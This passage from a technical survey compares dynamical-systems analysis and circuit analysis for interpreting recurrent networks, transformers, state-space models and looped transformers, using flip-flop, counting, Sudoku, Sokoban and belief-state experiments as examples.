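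For example, one input might be "write 1, ignore 0, read" and the other "write 0, ignore 0, read", with correct answers 1 and 0. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second changes the second answer to 1, that head carries the stored bit. If the answer stays at 0, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may carry the bit too.

Copying the values of units that closely follow a variable may not be enough to transfer that variable between runs. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained a 20-unit LSTM to count. Two of its units followed the count closely, but copying their values into another run gave the right behaviour only 39.9% of the time, because the count was spread over more units.

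| | Dynamical analysis | Circuit analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit of explanation | Fixed points, modes and manifolds of the whole state | Features, attention heads, neurons and their connections |
| Main evidence | Numerical search, linearization, pushes to the state | Patching and removing components |
| Time | One update rule covers any number of steps | Each layer and token is a separate place in the graph |
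| Typical failure | Misses memory that never settles, and may not show which weights produce the dynamics | Explains typical inputs but not rare errors, and can miss redundant parts |

Both approaches can also miss a code such as the GRUs' onion representations if the analyst looks only for directions.

### The flip-flop in a transformer

A recurrent network can hold a bit in one of two attractors, but a transformer doesn't need to hold it because the whole input remains available. One attention head can attend to the last write and copy its bit.

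Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, tested how reliably transformers learn this. Their strings contained 256 instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. In training, 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The tests used sparse strings, where 98% were "ignore", and dense strings, where 10% were.

The transformers seemed perfect on new strings similar to the training strings but made scattered errors on both tests. The error rate varied between random seeds and between points in the same training run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth as much data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

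Liu and colleagues give two likely reasons for the errors. Attention spreads over more tokens as the input gets longer, and a head that attends sharply can still pick the wrong write. A simple head shows why improving performance on one test can hurt it on the other. Suppose the head gives an instruction $d$ places back a score of $c - ad$ if it is a write and $-ad$ if it is an ignore. In a run of consecutive writes, the last one always outweighs all the earlier ones together only if $a$ is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. But with $a = 0.7$ and $c = 20$, the ignored bits can outweigh a write that is 29 or more instructions back. Writes are on average 10 instructions apart in training and 100 apart in the sparse test.

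A larger $c$ would work for any fixed length, so transformers can represent a solution, but training doesn't find it. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different settings. Sharpening the attention reduced errors about tenfold, but errors nearly disappeared only when they added sparse and dense strings to the training data. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

On a simpler version of the task, one attention head in a sharpened model matched the ideal pattern exactly, but sharpened models still made mistakes, such as attending to the first write instead of the last. Finding the right head therefore explains the usual behaviour but doesn't show that the model is reliable.

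Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, tested whether the conflict between content and position causes the errors. Their method, threshold relative attention, removes tokens with low scores and then measures distance by counting only the tokens that remain. In the example above, ignored instructions would no longer add to the distance, so $a = 0.7$ would work at any gap. They counted a string as correct only if the model got everything right:

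| How the model represents position | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explicit position | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Learned relative distance | 41.2% | 70.5% |
| Rotary encoding | 100% | 72.8% |
| Contextual position encoding | 100% | 95.1% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100% | 100% |

Every method scored 100% on strings like those in training. The results are averages over four small models per method, so they are better evidence of the architecture's tendencies than of the limits of current language models.

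The attractor account fits the LSTM's result, because an attractor would hold a bit as securely after 1,000 ignored instructions as after ten. However, Liu and colleagues didn't search for attractors, and an LSTM could also keep the bit by closing its gates.

### Counting with and without a running total

Grant and colleagues compared how GRUs, LSTMs and two-layer transformers count. The models read between 1 and 20 items and then had to output the same number of response tokens, followed by an end marker. The recurrent networks stored one count in a subspace of the state, increasing it with each item and decreasing it with each response. Copying the values in this subspace from one run into another usually changed the number of responses as expected. The copies failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the count behaves like a graded quantity rather than a set of separate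 symbols.

The transformers kept no running total. Grant and colleagues replaced the latest token's entire vector after the first layer with one from another sequence. The transformers still continued their original count in 96.4% of cases, because their second layer attended to the earlier tokens. In a recurrent network, replacing the whole state would replace all the stored information about earlier inputs.

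A running total that changes one token at a time needs a new attention layer for each update, since a layer can use only the results of the layer below. A single head can instead average over all the tokens at once, counting each item as +1 and each response as −1. The average reaches zero when the model should stop. One response earlier, it is $1/(2n-1)$ for $n$ items, which is 0.2 for three items but only 0.026 for 20. Like a contracting counter, this solution needs more precision as the number of items grows, though for a different reason.

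Patching couldn't always identify the algorithm. When items and responses used the same token, flexible linear maps made the GRUs fit two different programs with over 95% accuracy. One program counts up and then down, and the other keeps two separate counts that both go up. A plot of one network's states narrowed down the explanation and suggested a third account. The state moved in the same direction during both phases, and its speed during the responses depended on the number of items.

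Transformers can keep a running total by writing it out, because they read their own output back as input, but this doesn't make them count reliably. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to track a state over sequences of up to 20 steps, then tested them on longer ones. An LSTM was perfect up to 30 steps, while transformers that wrote out their intermediate states generalized poorly. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports near-perfect tracking up to about the training length, then a steep drop.

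### Why fixed points don't carry over directly

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, argues that researchers should treat transformers as dynamical systems, but names several places where the analogy is weak. Two of them concern a trained model in use. From one layer to the next, the token vectors follow

$$x^{\ell+1} = x^\ell + f^\ell(x^\ell)$$

The function $f^\ell$ has different weights in every layer, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may change in the next. There are also only 6 to about 100 layers, while an attractor describes what happens after many repetitions of the same update. An analyst can still compute each layer's Jacobian to see how disturbances grow, but only over a finite number of steps.

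Text generation applies the same function repeatedly, but each new token lengthens the stored context, so the full state never returns to an earlier value. A model stuck repeating a phrase can be described as being in a loop only if the analyst considers only the recent tokens.

Dynamical ideas can still make useful predictions about such loops. Suppose that the repeated token's score is higher than its best competitor's by $\Delta$. At sampling temperature $T$, the model picks the competitor with probability of about $e^{-\Delta/T}$. It should therefore escape within about $N$ tokens if

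$$T \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln N}$$

With $\Delta = 5$, the temperature is about 1.1 for 100 tokens and 0.54 for 10,000. In experiments on the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid found that the gap grows while a loop continues and then levels off, and that the temperature needed does fall like $1/\ln N$. Methods based on this analysis removed loops but didn't produce more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

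### State-space models

State-space models are a more natural fit, because they carry a state of fixed size from token to token. In Mamba-2, a recent model of this kind, the state of each head follows an update of the form

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

The input sets the number $a_t$, between 0 and 1, and the vector $b_t$. In an ideal flip-flop, which needs only one dimension, a write sets $a_t = 0$ and $b_t = \pm 1$, and an ignored instruction sets $a_t = 1$ and $b_t = 0$.

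When the model ignores its input and $a_t = 1$, every value of $h$ is a fixed point, so any error in the stored value persists. If $a_t$ is slightly below 1, the stored value gradually decays. A tanh flip-flop has two attractors that correct small errors, but this update can't have exactly two fixed points because it is linear in $h$.

In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) trained small Mamba-2 models on flip-flop strings of up to 50 tokens. On strings of 51 to 100 tokens, a one-layer model got 96.25% right and a two-layer model 99.05%. Zhou then added an instruction that cancels the last write and restores the bit before it, so the model has to remember earlier writes. The two-layer model's accuracy on longer strings fell to 87.35%. On a harder test of 11 writes followed by 10 undos, its accuracy was 41.1%.

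Zhou concludes that the model learned to flip the current bit at each undo. This shortcut gives the right answer when the last two writes differ, but it can't fully explain the model's results on the harder test. Ten flips cancel out and leave the last bit written, which would match the first bit about half the time if the bits were random. The ablations that support the shortcut covered only sequences the model got right, so they provide little evidence about why it failed on the others.

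### Looped transformers

Looped transformers apply the same block of layers several times before producing an output, so they can do more computation without more weights. The input tokens stay constant across passes, as fixed-point analysis requires.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama adapted for looping settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. In the three that settled, the state still changed from layer to layer but followed the same closed path on every loop.

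If a block with two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, leaves $X$ unchanged, then $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides shows that $Y = B_1(X)$ is a fixed point of the block that starts with the second layer. The block therefore has a fixed point for each starting layer, usually a different one, and the attention patterns also repeat on each pass.

The three models that settled receive the original input again on every pass, but Ouro doesn't. The one-variable model $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + e$ converges to $2e$, which depends on the input $e$. If $e$ enters only at the start, the model becomes $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t$, which converges to zero whatever $e$ was. Repeating the input doesn't always make a model stable, because untrained models with Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers were unstable with or without it.

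In three adapted models, the matrix that carries the state directly to the next pass had a largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.45 to 0.52. These values are consistent with convergence but don't prove it, because the full Jacobian also depends on the attention layers and MLPs.

Blayney and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they replaced that matrix with a single number and trained otherwise similar models with at most 16 loops. When the number was 0.25, predictions stayed equally good in tests of up to 128 loops, but when it was 1, they got worse beyond the training range.

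On a set of mathematics problems, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens oscillated or kept drifting instead of settling at a fixed point. A long system prompt raised this to 0.14%. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye.

The speed of convergence also varies between tokens. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (Logan, 2026) reports that half the tokens in a smaller model had settled by the sixth loop, while about 10% were still changing at the eighth. Stopping each token when its output stabilized matched the quality of eight loops while using an average of 4.94. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that in Huginn, later tokens can settle before earlier ones, and a token's position only weakly predicts how fast it settles (correlation of 0.14).

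Looping a transformer's layers is different from carrying a state along the sequence. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that a looped transformer still can't track a changing state indefinitely, because information can pass through only as many updates as there are layers and loops. This matches the results in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), where looping extended state tracking to longer inputs but accuracy approached chance on much longer ones.

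### Wrong answers that are attractors

The hierarchical reasoning model is a recurrent network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once it represents the correct answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found that this assumption holds for the difficult Sudokus the model trained on but often fails for very easy ones. On puzzles with a single row or cell missing, the model kept its answer stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data removed the problem.

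On difficult puzzles, the state sometimes settled at a fixed point that represented a wrong answer. Ren and Liu started the model from different states around one correct and one incorrect fixed point. The state moved to whichever fixed point was closer, and a clear boundary separated the starting states that led to each. The boundary plays the same role as the one between two memories in a flip-flop.

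If the model gets stuck near the wrong attractor, starting it differently should help. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits to create equivalent puzzles, used several saved versions of the model and took a majority vote among the runs that finished:

| Method | Difficult Sudokus solved |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Several saved versions | 64.2% |
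| Relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The improvement fits the attractor account, but voting can also help by averaging out unrelated errors. The plots also show only a plane through a much larger state space. Searching the full space for a saddle on the boundary, and then pushing the state across that boundary, would test the account more directly.

Some developers now build fixed points into their models. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes models that stop when their state converges and others that learn attractors corresponding to solutions.

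### Circuits in a recurrent planner

Circuit analysis can also work well on recurrent networks. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The network has three convolutional LSTM layers and applies them three times before each move. Its state has 96 channels, each with one value per board square.

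They inspected every channel and found 59 that represent planned paths. For example, high values in a "right" channel mark squares from which the player or a box will later move right. To test the labels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

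Editing the path channels for boxes and the player changed the next move as intended in 88.1% of cases. Editing the player's channels alone worked in 53.2% of cases, since those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Small convolutional filters extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase a dead end, so another route can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found similar channels and filters in four other networks.

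This works partly because a convolutional network uses the same weights at every square, so a channel has a consistent meaning everywhere on the board. Units in ordinary recurrent networks seldom have such clear roles. The explanation is also incomplete, since 21 channels are still unlabelled.

Dynamical analysis could add to the circuit analysis. Competing paths suppress each other until only the strongest remains, much like in the winner-take-all networks described earlier. A fixed-point search with the board held constant would show whether the competing paths correspond to separate attractors and how large a perturbation would switch the network between them.

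### Belief states

A third approach starts from the data instead of the network. Suppose that a hidden process generates the tokens. To predict them as well as possible, an observer needs a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state the process might be in. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, then after token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

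The matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

For example, a process might repeat 0, 1 and a random bit forever. Before any observations, each of the three positions in the cycle has probability 1/3. After a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is also a 1, that second 1 must be the random bit, so a 0 must come next.

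*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent beliefs about the hidden state of the process generating their data. For one process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal in a triangle. The same fractal appeared in a plane within the model's 64-dimensional final vectors. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

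In another process, several different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token. The model still represented these beliefs differently, though the pattern became clear only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%.

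The theory doesn't depend on the architecture, so it predicts that a recurrent network trained on the same data should represent the same beliefs. The belief update also has the form of a recurrent update. After the first write in a flip-flop, there are only two possible beliefs about the stored bit. A recurrent network can hold them in two attractors, and a transformer can work out the current one from the context. But Shai and colleagues experimented on transformers, so their results support the account only for that architecture. The maps they fitted show that the information is present, but patching the belief directions would be needed to test whether the model uses it.

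### Which approach to use

The best starting point depends on both the model and the question:

| Model | Question | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vanilla RNN, GRU or LSTM | How long does it remember, and what makes it switch? | Fixed points, slow points and modes |
| Recurrent network with interpretable units | How does it build its answer? | Circuits between the units |
| Ordinary transformer | Which tokens and components produce an output? | Attention heads, neurons and patching |
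| State-space model | What does it keep, and for how long? | Dynamics within a layer, then patching between layers |
| Looped transformer | Will more loops help, and why do wrong answers persist? | Fixed points of the block, then circuits within one pass |

Dynamical analysis is better suited to finding how long a memory lasts and which disturbances it survives, because a list of components doesn't show this. Circuit analysis is more useful for deciding which weights to change, since a map of attractors may not identify them. Circuit analysis suited the Sokoban network because the researchers could use their explanation to make the network handle a larger board. AlgZoo sets predicting rare errors as the standard for both RNNs and transformers, and neither approach has an easy way to do this.

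Using both dynamical and circuit analysis is often practical. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) used a repeating pattern across loops to decide where to look, then found a simple circuit that reproduces the computation.

Models that combine attention with recurrence are harder to classify. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) finds that attention can learn shortcuts that stop the model from tracking its state properly, unless attention training starts later. The state-swapping test that Grant and colleagues used on transformers is a good way to check such a model. The analyst replaces the recurrent state with one from another input and leaves the stored tokens alone. If the output follows the new state, the memory is in the recurrent part, and the analyst should start with a fixed-point search. If the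 output doesn't change, the model is getting its answer from the stored tokens, and the analyst should trace the attention heads first.
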